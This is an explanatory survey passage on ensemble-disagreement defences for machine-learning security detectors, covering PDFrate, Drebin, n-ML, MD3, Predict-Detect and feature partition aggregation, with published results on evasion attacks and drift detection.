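The attack software could also influence only 68 of the 202 attributes, according to the first version of the work, *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2015). Many attributes depend on one another, so changing one disturbs others, and the attacker could not match a harmless file exactly. Designers often remove redundant attributes because they add little accuracy, but here the redundancy made the detector harder to fool.

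### A malicious file inside a harmless one

Another set of attacks, by Maiorca and colleagues, added malicious content to harmless documents with as few visible changes as possible. Smutz and Stavrou tested 100 files of each of three types. The table shows how many passed as benign.

| Hidden content | Contagio version | University version |
|---|---|---|
| A program | 77 | 0 |
| A script | 30 | 0 |
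| A complete malicious PDF | 93 | 81 |

The larger training set solved the problem for programs and scripts but not for the hidden PDF. That PDF was in a compressed part of the outer file, and PDFrate's website does not decompress such parts before measuring the attributes. The measurements therefore described what looked like a harmless document. All 1,000 trees received the same measurements, so neither more trees nor a different voting rule would have helped.

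When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden PDF and tested it by itself, 97.6% of the trees in the Contagio version and all of the trees in the University version voted "malicious". In practice, PDFrate usually runs inside software that does this extraction first. If all the members of an array share one measurement step, the whole array can fail at that step, even if the members use different attributes.

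### Missed attacks against uncertain files

The 50% agreement threshold can be adjusted. Raising it makes more files uncertain, so fewer attacks get through. The table shows the results for the University version, using the 100 files from the full-knowledge attack on the Contagio version.

| Agreement threshold | Malicious votes that count as uncertain | Harmless files left uncertain | Attacks passed as benign, out of 100 |
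|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0% | 84 |
| 10% | 45–55% | 0.06% | 69 |
| 20% | 40–60% | 0.15% | 31 |
| 30% | 35–65% | 0.26% | 12 |
| 50% | 25–75% | 0.46% | 7 |
| 80% | 10–90% | 1.27% | 0 |
| 90% | 5–95% | 3.01% | 0 |

Most of the improvement requires few checks. At a threshold of 30%, the defender has to check about 260 harmless files in every 100,000 and misses 12 attacks instead of 84. Stopping the last seven attacks requires a threshold of 80% and nearly three times as many checks as at 50%. At 100%, where one dissenting tree makes a file uncertain, the defender would have to check 46.4% of harmless files.

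Only the lower end of the uncertain range affects how many attacks get through. At the 50% threshold, any file with more than a quarter of the votes against it is stopped or checked, so a minority of votes is enough to raise an alarm. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compared voting rules for detectors of spam text messages and also found that a minority rule resisted manipulation best. Rules that flagged a message only when most or all detectors agreed were easier to defeat, because a manipulation could exploit weaknesses the models shared.

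### Retraining on the flagged files

Uncertain files are also useful for training, because the existing data covers them poorly. Smutz and Stavrou ran the original Contagio version on the 10,000 files they had set aside, and it rated 200 uncertain or malicious. They added these 200 to the training data with the correct labels, trained a new forest and tested it on the other 100,000 files.

Adding the 200 flagged files reduced the number of harmless files left uncertain from 1,611 to 209. Adding 2,500 random files instead reduced it to 363, 7,500 to 218, and all 10,000 to 182. The 200 flagged files therefore helped about as much as 7,500 random ones, and an analyst would have far fewer files to label. The paper's headline figure of 0.2% uncertain comes from the forest with all 10,000 extra files.

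Retraining also made the forest worse at recognising some malicious files. In the original forest, more than half the trees voted "malicious" for every malicious file, but in the retrained one, fewer than half did for 14 of the 273. The forest still classed those 14 as uncertain, so a defender who checked uncertain files would find them, but a majority vote would have let them through.

The method depends on correct labels for the flagged files. Chinavle and colleagues had earlier used agreement between spam filters to decide when to retrain, and they took the majority's answer as the label. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, warn that retraining on users' files without true labels exposes the classifier to poisoning. An attacker who knows that uncertain files go into the training data also knows which kinds of file to submit. Smutz and Stavrou recognised this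 risk but saw no obvious way to exploit it.

### New families of Android malware

Smutz and Stavrou also tested the method on Android malware, using the data from the Drebin detector. Drebin uses a single support vector machine with more than 500,000 possible attributes. They replaced the support vector machine with a random forest of 1,000 trees and 891 attributes. With a majority vote, the forest was about as accurate as Drebin.

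They then simulated the arrival of a new kind of malware by removing one malware family at a time from the training data and testing the detectors on that family. On average over 20 families, the forest classified 75.2% of the apps as uncertain and 8.2% as malicious. Drebin's original detector flagged 50.6% as malicious.

Three families were unusual. The detectors did not need examples of one because it was so similar to other malware. The forest rated most apps in the other two harmless, in one case because Drebin's attributes cannot reliably identify the family and in the other because the family was unlike the rest. Excluding these three families, the forest rated 89.7% of the apps uncertain or malicious, and the original detector flagged 53.2%.

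The comparison is biased towards the forest, because the forest flagged more harmless apps as suspicious than Drebin did. It rated 4.5% of them uncertain and 0.35% malicious, while Drebin's false alarm rate was about 1%. Drebin would also have caught more new malware if its threshold had allowed five times as many false alarms. The uncertain share of harmless apps is about ten times that of the University version on PDF files, so checking them all would be much more work.

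These apps were new, and nobody had altered them to evade the forest. Uncertainty seems to work better for new malware than for deliberate evasion. Li (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, built 24 Android malware detectors by combining four existing detectors with six methods of estimating uncertainty. The estimates helped when the data had changed since training, but failed against evasion attacks.

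### What makes the members disagree

A random forest samples both training records and attributes, so its results do not show which kind of sampling produces the useful disagreement. Smutz and Stavrou separated the two in an experiment with support vector machines. A support vector machine draws one boundary between malicious and harmless files, and a file's distance from that boundary indicates how confident the classification is.

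Šrndić and Laskov's study included an attack designed for support vector machines. A single support vector machine gave the altered files an average probability of only 8.9% of being malicious. It was confident in the wrong answer, so its confidence did not help reveal the error.

Smutz and Stavrou then built arrays of 100 support vector machines. In some arrays, each machine was trained on all the records but only a random subset of the attributes. In others, each was trained on a random subset of the records with all the attributes. The table gives results for 100 files of each type. An attack counts as caught if the verdict is uncertain or malicious.

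| What each member received | Harmless files rated benign | Unaltered malware rated malicious | Attacks caught, attacker knows attributes | Attacks caught, attacker also has training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of attributes | 2 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 7.5% of attributes | 41 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% of attributes | 93 | 98 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% of attributes | 94 | 98 | 5 | 1 |
| 12.5% of records | 100 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
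| 25% of records | 100 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of records | 100 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| All attributes and records | 100 | 98 | 0 | 0 |

Arrays that varied only the records caught no attacks. The array in the last row is effectively 100 copies of the same machine, and one whose members each had a different eighth of the records did no better against the attacks. Random samples from the same collection are much alike, so members trained on them draw similar boundaries, and a file that gets past one gets past them all. Smutz and Stavrou were surprised that sampling the records did not improve the results in any setting. They suggest that their training data may have had too little variety, so record sampling might do better on other data.

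When each member uses 10% of the attributes, it depends on a different small part of the file's description. An attacker can beat a machine that uses every attribute by changing enough of them to outweigh the rest. To beat the array, the attacker has to make the file look harmless on most of the subsets at once, which requires imitating a harmless file more completely.

However, the array caught altered files by marking them uncertain, not malicious. In a more detailed breakdown for the 10% setting, 97 of the 100 files from the attacker who knew only the attributes were marked uncertain, and three passed as benign. (The table above, from a separate part of the paper, lists 99 caught.) For each of the 97, fewer than half the learners voted malicious, so a majority vote would have passed them all. The result therefore depends on both the attribute sampling and the uncertain verdict.

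### A narrow range of useful settings

The collapse between 10% and 12.5% is striking because it seems unlikely that the members suddenly became alike. PDFrate has 202 attributes, so if the array used them all, each member went from about 20 attributes to about 25. If the attacker can alter 68 of the 202, as in the mimicry attacks, the altered share of a member's attributes averages a third in both cases, and its standard deviation across members falls only from about 10 to 9 percentage points.

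The position of the 25% line may explain more. The attack files come from the same procedure and probably get similar numbers of malicious votes, so a moderate change in the average could move nearly all of them across the line. If we treat a file's votes as 100 independent draws, an average of 34% malicious votes would put about 97 files in 100 above the line, and an average of 19% would put only about five above it. A different threshold might have made the decline more gradual.

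The defender has to choose the number of attributes before seeing the attack. On unaltered files, the 12.5% setting is slightly better than 10%, and giving every member all the attributes is better still. A defender who tuned the array for ordinary accuracy would therefore choose a setting that catches almost no attacks. Using too few attributes is also impractical, because at 7.5% the array fails to clear more than half the harmless files. Smutz and Stavrou found no similar need to tune the random forests, but they did not study this closely.

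Using different kinds of attributes also slightly increases disagreement on ordinary files. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) measured this effect in an array of 15 members that sort malware into 17 families. Members that used the same kind of attributes disagreed on 17% of files on average, and members that used different kinds disagreed on 22%.

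Other detectors combine different algorithms. *AMDS* (2026), which looks for attacks in network traffic, uses six classifiers of different types and treats the variance of their predictions as a warning sign.

### Attackers who aim for agreement

The mimicry attacks on PDFrate tried to make files look harmless, but an attacker who knows about the uncertain verdict needs at least three-quarters of the trees to agree on "benign". Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, developed two algorithms for finding small changes that fool a collection of trees, and found random forests "extremely susceptible" to them in a test on handwritten digits. This contradicts Smutz and Stavrou's later view that attacking a random forest as directly as a support vector machine is impractical because the forest's boundary is so complicated.

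Xu and colleagues attacked an open-source copy of PDFrate with an automated search that used the detector's score as feedback. For each of the 500 starting files, the search found a working malicious file that scored below 50%. This took less than six days in total on one desktop computer. The search stopped as soon as a file's score fell below 50%, so many of these files may have been uncertain under the new rule.

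The same team then tested Smutz and Stavrou's stricter threshold. In the talk *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, Evans, Xu and Qi (2017) presented it as a possible defence and showed that the search could also find malicious files with scores below 25%, which at least three-quarters of the trees classified as benign. Smutz and Stavrou had suggested hiding the exact score from users, but according to the talk, attackers need only the final verdict.

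*DeepTrust* (2025), an Android malware detector, addresses the feedback problem differently. The paper argues that a combined score helps attackers, who can make small changes and watch the score move. *DeepTrust* instead runs its detectors in a fixed sequence, with a separate decision at each step. Each detector must still be strong by itself. *CARE* (2024), which tested defences on five security data sets, found that simply combining models did not stop attackers who adapted to the combination.

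Xu and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on attacks between learners that use different attributes. Besides PDFrate, they attacked Hidost, a support vector machine whose attributes record which objects appear where in a PDF's internal structure. PDFrate relies more on counts, sizes and positions.

| Attack designed against | Starting files for which the attack also passed the other detector |
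|---|---|
| PDFrate | 2 of 500 |
| Hidost | 388 of 500 |

If a defender ran both detectors and checked every disagreement, an attack on PDFrate alone would almost always raise the alarm. An attack on Hidost would get 78% of the files past both detectors, so those files would raise no alarm. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each detector measures. Changing a file's structure enough to fool Hidost also changes many of PDFrate's counts, but changing the counts has little effect on the structure. The detectors also differ in their algorithms and training data, which may contribute.

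### Training networks to disagree

The PDF detectors disagree as a by-product of random sampling. In *n-ML*, named after N-version programming, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2019) deliberately trained neural networks to disagree about manipulated images. All the networks use the same pixels, so they differ only in what they learn to do with altered images.

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a horse so that ordinary networks classify it as a bird. One network in the array learns to classify such a picture as a ship, and another might learn to call it a truck, but all of them still learn to classify the unaltered picture as a horse. An alteration that would make ordinary networks agree on the wrong answer therefore splits the array's vote.

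To arrange this, Sharif and colleagues give each network a random reordering of the labels in which no label keeps its place. Mathematicians call this a derangement. If *t* is the label the attacker wants, the network's training label for the altered image is *D*(*t*), where *D* is its own derangement. Training minimises

average loss on ordinary images + *λ* × average loss on altered images,

where the loss measures how far the network's answer is from the training label. A larger *λ* puts more weight on the disagreement. The best value in their tests was 2.

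Once the networks are in use, the array gives an answer only if at least a set number of them agree, and otherwise flags the image as manipulated. Raising that number stops more attacks but also rejects more ordinary images. When all five networks had to agree, 84.82% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images got a correct answer. If the networks had made their errors independently, the figure would have been 69.31%. Shared errors on ordinary images help here because they leave more images that every network gets right.

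Sharif and colleagues tested the array against attackers who aimed for agreement. For each image, the attacker tried every wrong label in turn and succeeded if enough networks accepted any one of them. The attackers differed in what they knew:

- An attacker who did not know about the defence never succeeded against nine networks on CIFAR-10, and the array classified 94.5% of ordinary images correctly. A single adversarially trained network was right on 87.24% of ordinary images, and 14.02% of attacks on it succeeded.
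- An attacker who knew about the defence and trained a similar array succeeded 1.56% of the time on pictures of traffic signs, with 98.3% accuracy on ordinary images.
- An attacker with full access to 18 networks succeeded at most 8.2% of the time on the traffic signs, but the settings that achieved this reduced ordinary accuracy to between 86% and 93%.

When attackers had full access, the advantage was less clear on the other data sets. On handwritten digits, 18 networks let through 1.3% of attacks, compared with 3.7% for the adversarially trained network, but their accuracy on ordinary images was 95.22% instead of 99.25%. The attacks also made the same kinds of small pixel changes that the networks had trained on. Sharif and colleagues did not test other kinds, such as stickers on a real traffic sign.

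The method cannot create disagreement in a detector that only separates malicious files from harmless ones. Sharif and colleagues consider this perhaps its most notable weakness. The 43 traffic-sign labels give the networks many ways to disagree, and even ten labels have 1,334,961 derangements, although at most nine of them can differ from one another at every label. Two labels have only one derangement, which swaps them. An attacker wants the detector to label a malicious file "harmless", and the swap turns that label back into "malicious", which is correct. Every network would then learn the same correct answer, which is ordinary adversarial training.

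## Predict-Detect: a hidden learner that watches a data stream

An attacker who gets nearly all the members of an array to answer "harmless" raises no alarm, as the searches for low-scoring PDF files showed. Those attackers could work against the whole array because every member's vote affected the answers they saw. Predict-Detect, a design from the University of Louisville, keeps one learner's answers inside the system, so attackers cannot study it. The defender watches for a change in how often the hidden and visible learners disagree over a stream of inputs.

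A defender could instead measure accuracy directly by continuously labelling a sample of the stream, but labels are expensive. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) estimates that labelling 0.5% of the roughly 500 million messages then posted to Twitter each day would cost $50,000 a day and occupy about 350 workers. Watching the attributes for any change needs no labels, but it raises alarms over changes that don't harm the classifier.

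### MD3: counting uncertain inputs

Sethi and Kantardzic's first method, MD3 (Margin Density Drift Detection), uses disagreement to decide when to request labels. In one version, 20 decision trees, each with a random half of the attributes, vote on every input. An input counts as uncertain if the vote for "malicious" is between 25% and 75%, the same range as in Smutz and Stavrou's main tests. MD3 tracks the share of uncertain inputs. When the share moves too far from its usual value in either direction, MD3 requests labels for the next few hundred inputs and retrains the classifier if accuracy has fallen.

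The table gives results from *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* on four security data sets that change over time. A support vector machine made the predictions, and the trees only determined when to request labels.

| Data | Accuracy, no response | Accuracy, MD3 | Labels MD3 used | Accuracy, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5% | 89.2% | 18.9% | 90.6% |
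| SpamAssassin email | 67.0% | 92.8% | 12.6% | 92.8% |
| Phishing web pages | 86.9% | 90.8% | 5.3% | 92.9% |
| Network intrusion | 79.6% | 89.9% | 7.9% | 90.1% |

MD3 depends on redundant attributes. When Sethi and Kantardzic replaced the trees with a single model that relied on only a few attributes, MD3 raised no alarm on the phishing pages, and accuracy stayed at 86.9%.

Predict-Detect also depends on some attributes staying the same while others change. In an artificial data set with 15 useful attributes, Sethi and Kantardzic shifted the values for one class, one attribute at a time. The share of uncertain inputs jumped when six useful attributes had shifted and the error rate jumped at seven, so the warning came just before the errors did. But in a test with only two attributes, both shifted at once, and the error rate rose by 50 percentage points while the share of uncertain inputs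 did not change. They considered such a change rare in practice.

### An attacker who avoids disagreement

An attacker can bring about this rare change on purpose. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, simulated one who sees only whether the system accepts or rejects an input:

1. The attacker sends probes and records the answers.
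2. The attacker trains an array on those answers, with 50 support vector machines that each use half the attributes.
3. The attacker discards every probe on which fewer than 90% of these machines agree.
4. The attacker mixes the remaining accepted probes with one another, adds small variations and sends the results as the attack.

The third step removes the inputs that would make the learners in the defender's array disagree. On phishing pages, it cut the share of successful attacks that fell in the uncertain range from 62% to 19%. On data that separate human mouse movements from those of bots, the share fell from 19% to 0.2%. Over 99% of the attacks left after filtering got past the classifier, slightly more than without the filter.

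This problem gets worse when the visible classifier uses more attributes, because the attacker must then imitate legitimate inputs more completely. If the imitation is good enough, the defender has nothing to detect or retrain on.

### How Predict-Detect works

In Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, the defender therefore leaves half the attributes out of the visible classifier. The procedure has six steps:

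1. Rank the attributes by how well each one separates the two classes in the training data. The score compares the gap between the class averages with the spread within each class.
2. Deal the ranked attributes alternately to two learners. One gets the attributes ranked first, third, fifth and so on, and the other gets the rest.
3. Train each learner with the other's attributes blanked out, meaning that a fixed value replaces them in every record.
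4. Answer every input with the first learner only. The second learner also judges each input, but nobody outside the system sees its answer.
5. Track how often the two disagree, and request labels if the rate moves too far from normal.
6. If the labels confirm a drop in accuracy, retrain both learners.

Dealing by rank prevents one learner from getting most of the informative attributes, which could happen in a random split. It also tends to separate near-duplicates. The attributes *x* and 2*x* from the 2019 example have the same score, so they are next to each other in the ranking and normally go to different learners. This helps if an attacker can alter one without the other, but does harm if the same change affects both, as with the number of links in an email and the number of websites it links to. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest more careful splitting methods when correlated attributes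 change together.

The running disagreement rate after input *t* is

*D*ₜ = *λD*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *λ*)*s*ₜ, with *λ* = (*N* − 1)/*N*,

where *s*ₜ is 1 if the learners disagree on the input and 0 if they agree. With *N* = 500, each new input has a weight of 1/500, and everything more than 500 inputs old has a combined weight of 37%.

To find the normal rate, the defender divides the training data into ten parts, trains both learners on nine and measures their disagreement on the tenth, then repeats this for each part. The ten results have an average *D*₀ and a standard deviation *σ*. The system suspects an attack when

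|*D*ₜ − *D*₀| > *θσ*.

After an alarm, the defender labels the next *N* inputs and measures the visible learner's accuracy on them. The defender confirms the attack if accuracy has dropped by more than *θ* times its standard deviation, and otherwise discards the labels. Sethi and Kantardzic set *θ* to 3 in their main tests.

When retraining, the defender can either keep the old split of attributes or rank the attributes again and divide them anew between the learners. Keeping the old split leaves the hidden attributes hidden, but the visible learner must continue to use attributes that the attacker has already learned to imitate. A new split usually produces better learners but exposes some of the hidden attributes. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest making a new split only when the old one no longer gives sufficient accuracy.

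### Tests with one attack

Existing data sets cannot show how an attacker would respond to a particular classifier, so Sethi and Kantardzic simulated the responses. Each stream had 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. After the first 1,000, the attacker began to add a few probes. From input 10,000 onwards, every malicious input was an attack built with the filtering method above. MD3 used an array of 50 support vector machines in these tests, and each learner in Predict-Detect was a similar array.

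The table gives average accuracy over the whole stream in ten runs.

| Data | No response | MD3 | Predict-Detect, split kept | Predict-Detect, reshuffled | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 85.4% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits (0 or 8) | 71.9% | 71.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

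Attack inputs make up a quarter of each stream, so if all of them get through, average accuracy falls by about 25 points. The drop was close to that with no response and with MD3, which never raised an alarm.

Predict-Detect with reshuffling used 2.5% of the labels on every data set, which is 500 labels, or exactly one check. When the defender kept the split, false alarms raised this to 4.2% in the phishing test and 5% on the artificial data. Half of the 500 inputs collected for labelling are malicious, so about 250 more attacks get through between the alarm and the retraining.

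These conditions favour the defender. An attack that suddenly takes over half the traffic causes a large jump in disagreement. The simulation also draws the legitimate inputs from the learners' training records, so the learners probably disagree less about them than they would about new inputs.

### Repeated attacks and fewer hidden attributes

Sethi and Kantardzic then ran five attacks in a row, each against the retrained system, over 100,000 inputs.

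| Data | No response | MD3 | Predict-Detect, split kept | Predict-Detect, reshuffled | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 55.1% | 54.9% | 87.7% | 90.5% | 94.8% |
| Mouse movements | 54.8% | 54.9% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Phishing pages | 50.7% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 52.9% | 73.0% | 91.5% | 93.5% | 95.0% |

With reshuffling, Predict-Detect raised five alarms on every data set and used 5% of the labels. With the old split, it raised up to seven. MD3 raised two alarms each on the phishing pages and the digits, and none on the other data.

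The simulated attacker begins each round with no knowledge from earlier ones. A real attacker could remember what it had learned, and Sethi and Kantardzic warn that reshuffling might let an attacker work out the importance of all the attributes over several rounds. If each reshuffle assigned attributes at random, an attribute would have only a 1/32 chance of staying hidden through five splits. Legitimate inputs do not change in these tests, so what the attacker learned about them in earlier rounds would still be useful.

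In the tests with one attack, hiding fewer attributes had little effect on accuracy. With reshuffling, accuracy on the phishing pages was 91% when the defender hid half the attributes, 92% with a quarter hidden and 93% with a tenth. On the digits it rose from 94% to 96%. But with only a tenth hidden, the system raised two alarms on the phishing pages and three on the digits, although there was only one attack. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding 25% to 50% of the important attributes.

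### What the attacker must not know

All of these results assume the attacker learns about the system only by probing the visible learner. Suppose every legitimate record has the value 1 for two attributes, every malicious record has 0 for both, and the visible learner uses only the first. Probing reveals that the first attribute has to be 1, but it cannot reveal the normal value of the second, which never affects the visible learner's answer. An attacker who sets the second at random gets it wrong half the time, and the hidden learner then disagrees with the visible one.

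The attacker still learned something about the hidden half by probing. Sethi and colleagues hid a random half of the attributes, attacked a classifier trained on the visible half and tried the same attacks on a classifier trained on the hidden half. At least 99% of the attacks fooled the visible classifier. On both sets of digits, 32% fooled the hidden classifier, compared with 47% on phishing pages, 65% on mouse movements and 67% on artificial data. Most attacks on one learner can therefore also fool another that uses different attributes, even if the attacker has never received an answer from the second.

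An attacker with examples of legitimate inputs does not need to probe. A phisher can copy a real bank's page, and the copy will include normal values for many hidden attributes, whether or not the phisher knows they matter. The mimicry attacks on PDFrate worked the same way. Hiding a learner mainly protects attributes the attacker cannot copy, such as the age of the phishing site's domain.

Security engineers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design. Sethi and colleagues argue that their approach respects this principle, because the attacker may know which attributes the system collects and is only misled about their importance. But an attacker who knows the design can rank the attributes using similar training data, split them in the same way and train a copy of the hidden learner. The defender could make this harder by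 pairing adjacent attributes in the ranking and randomly choosing which one in each pair goes to the hidden learner. With the 46 attributes of the phishing data, there would be 2²³ (about 8.4 million) possible splits.

Even a random split would not stay secret for long. An attacker can change one attribute at a time and see which ones never affect the answer. An attacker who knows about Predict-Detect would suspect that the hidden learner uses those attributes, but would still have to find out which values are normal.

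Hiding a learner has an advantage over answering at random. Sethi and colleagues tested a classifier that answered at random when its members disagreed, which lowered the attack success rate by an average of 22.9%. But when the attacker repeated each probe five times and kept only those with consistent answers, most of this reduction disappeared. Repetition does not help against a hidden learner, because its answers never reach the attacker.

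For the same reason, the defender cannot act on a single disagreement. If a mail provider held every message on which the learners disagreed, as in the uncertain verdict for PDF files, spammers would see the hidden learner's effect. A provider using Predict-Detect must deliver those messages until the labelled check is complete. Attackers could also exploit the alarm. Sethi and Kantardzic had warned that an adversary can make an over-reactive detector waste money on labels or use it to manipulate what the system learns. Attackers could do this to Predict-Detect by sending many inputs with odd values for the ignored attributes, and the defender would need 500 labels for each alarm.

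### The cost of withholding attributes

The visible learner has less information than it could have, even when nobody is attacking. Sethi and Kantardzic measured the effect of this by training support vector machines on separate parts of five data sets. The table gives the accuracy of the weakest machine in each case.

| Data | All attributes | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
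| Spam | 96.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| SpamAssassin email | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Network intrusion | 98.1% | 97.1% | 92.1% |
| Phishing pages | 96.3% | 92.1% | 88.2% |

For email, the loss is less than a point. The two email data sets have 499 attributes each, and the defender could divide either into ten parts and still lose no more than ten points. The defender could then keep several learners hidden and have one of them take over the predictions after an attack.

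For phishing pages, the error rate rises from 3.7% to as much as 7.9%. Whether this increase is acceptable depends on how often attacks would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose an undetected attack lowers accuracy by about ten points while it lasts. To justify a permanent loss of 4.2 points, such attacks would have to be under way, and go unnoticed without the hidden learner, about 42% of the time. The threshold is lower if a missed phishing page does more harm than a false alarm.

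### How many inputs an alarm needs

The number of inputs needed for a reliable alarm depends on the size of the attack. If the normal disagreement rate is *d*, the rate measured over *n* inputs has a standard error of √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*). In the earlier example of two learners with 5% error rates, *d* is 9.5%, so over 500 inputs the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. An alarm set at three standard errors goes off when disagreement exceeds about 13.4%.

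If an attack affects a tenth of the traffic and fools only one learner, disagreement rises to about 18%. In a batch of 500 inputs, that rise is 6.5 standard errors, and the chance of missing it is well below 1%. If the attack affects only 1% of the traffic, disagreement rises to 10.4%, and only about one in 80 batches of that size would trigger the alarm.

To make a rise of *r* equal to three standard errors, the defender needs

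*n* = 9*d*(1 − *d*)/*r*²

inputs. For the attack on 1% of traffic, *r* is 0.855 points and *n* is about 10,600. Since the expected rate is then exactly at the threshold, the alarm still fails to go off about half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 90% takes about 22,000 inputs.

The rise is proportional to the attack's share of the traffic, so an attack with a tenth of the share takes 100 times as many inputs to detect. An attacker willing to go slower therefore gets ten times as many malicious inputs through before the expected alarm, about 106 instead of 11.

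The calculation above assumes that the hidden learner performs as well on attack inputs as on any others. The next table instead uses the rates at which attacks fooled hidden learners in Sethi and colleagues' tests. It keeps the normal disagreement rate at 9.5% and assumes that the visible learner is always wrong about an attack input.

| Attacks that fool the hidden learner | Disagreement when 10% of traffic is an attack | Inputs needed, attack on 10% | Inputs needed, attack on 1% |
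|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (ordinary errors only) | 18.1% | 106 | 10,600 |
| 32% (digits) | 15.4% | 226 | 22,600 |
| 47% (phishing pages) | 13.9% | 409 | 40,900 |
| 67% (artificial data) | 11.9% | 1,400 | 140,000 |

If the hidden learner is wrong about two-thirds of the attack inputs, 500 inputs are usually not enough to detect even the larger attack.

A lower threshold finds attacks sooner but raises more false alarms. With a threshold of three standard errors in either direction, chance alone triggers the alarm in about 0.27% of batches. A mail provider that checked a million messages a day in batches of 500 would have about 5.4 false alarms a day and need about 2,700 labels to check them, at 500 labels each. At 1.5 standard errors, about 13% of normal batches would trigger the alarm.

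Predict-Detect's threshold may be quite different from three standard errors for 500 inputs, because *σ* comes from the ten parts of the training data. With 10,000 training records, each part has 1,000, and at a normal rate of 9.5% *σ* would be about 0.9 points. After a confirmed attack, the defender retrains on the 500 labelled inputs. If the defender also splits those into ten parts to set the new threshold, each part has only 50 inputs and *σ* is about 4.1 points. The alarm would then need a rise of more than 12 points, so a second attack on a tenth of the traffic would probably go unnoticed. The repeated attacks in the tests were large enough to avoid this problem.

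An attacker can also design changes to the data that evade the detector. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data streams can drift without triggering commonly used detection schemes.

### Confirming an alarm with labels

The labelled check can miss a small attack even after a correct alarm. Suppose the visible learner is normally right 95% of the time. Over 500 labelled inputs, its accuracy varies with a standard error of about one point, so the defender confirms an attack only if accuracy drops by about three points. An attack on 10% of the traffic lowers accuracy by 9.5 points, which the defender would easily confirm. An attack on 1% lowers it by less than one point, so the defender would usually dismiss the alarm and discard the labels. Confirming the smaller attack by the same standard would take about 4,700 labels.

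To make the labels more useful, Sethi and Kantardzic propose assigning up to half of them to inputs where the two learners disagree and the rest to inputs where they agree. They tested this on artificial data in which only 5% of the inputs were malicious, with the alarm threshold lowered to 1.5 standard deviations and 25 labels for every 500 inputs after an alarm. Random selection found about one malicious input among the 25, while selection by disagreement found about 12. Over the whole stream, the F1 score rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

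A sample chosen in this way makes the visible learner look much worse than it is. In the example with 5% errors and no attack, the visible learner is wrong on half the inputs where the two disagree, so it would be wrong on about a quarter of the labelled sample. To avoid confirming every false alarm, the defender should calculate the error rate as

*d* × (error rate where the learners disagree) + (1 − *d*) × (error rate where they agree),

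using the current disagreement rate for *d*. With no attack, this gives the correct 5%.

### Disagreement in streaming trees

The choice of learner also affects whether disagreement is a useful signal. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) compares neural networks with decision trees that grow as new data arrive. Its method looks for differences in disagreement between two copies of the array, whereas Predict-Detect tracks a running rate. It splits each batch of inputs into an earlier and a later part, and the current array labels both. The method then flips these labels and trains one copy of the array on each part. It measures how often each pair of members within a copy disagrees, and compares the results for the two copies using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could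 come from the same distribution. The method counts a significant difference as drift.

Predict-Detect counts disagreements between learners in their current state. Neves and colleagues measure how readily new data can make learners disagree, so their method works only if the learners change easily with further training.

The tests used arrays of 100 learners on artificial streams, each with 90,000 inputs and five changes. The table gives averages and totals over ten streams. HDDM-A, included for comparison, is a detector that uses correct labels to track errors.

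| Detector | Inputs until detection, abrupt changes | False alarms, abrupt | Inputs until detection, gradual changes | False alarms, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, neural networks | 907 | 14 | 1,628 | 24 |
| Disagreement, trees | 1,962 | 85 | 2,837 | 47 |
| HDDM-A, with labels | 301 | 25 | 2,281 | 11 |

Disagreement took about twice as long to reveal an abrupt change with trees as with neural networks, and the trees raised six times as many false alarms. The neural networks even detected gradual changes sooner on average than the detector that used labels, though with more false alarms.

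Neves and colleagues blame the trees' rigidity. A neural network can adjust all its weights in response to new data, but a growing tree mostly adds branches and rarely revises old ones, so training on flipped labels changes the tree's answers too little or too erratically. This explanation does not apply directly to the random forests in the PDF tests, which relied on ordinary votes and did not need to learn from each new batch. The changes in these streams, which included moving class boundaries and shifting clusters of data, were also not attacks, so nobody had chosen them to keep the learners in agreement.

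## Feature partition aggregation: a vote with a guarantee

In the cases so far, an array's protection has depended on how its learners respond to altered data, which a defender can only find out by testing. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, describe an array whose protection can be proved. Their method, feature partition aggregation, assigns each attribute to exactly one learner. Each learner trains on all the training records but uses only its own attributes, and the array outputs the label with the most votes.

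Only one learner uses each attribute, so altering an attribute can change at most one vote. For each prediction, the defender can therefore calculate a certificate, which is the number of attributes an attacker could alter, to any values, without changing the answer. (The ℓ₀ in the title refers to counting altered attributes.) The proof makes no assumption about whether the learners' errors are independent or how often attacks transfer.

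### Deriving the certificate

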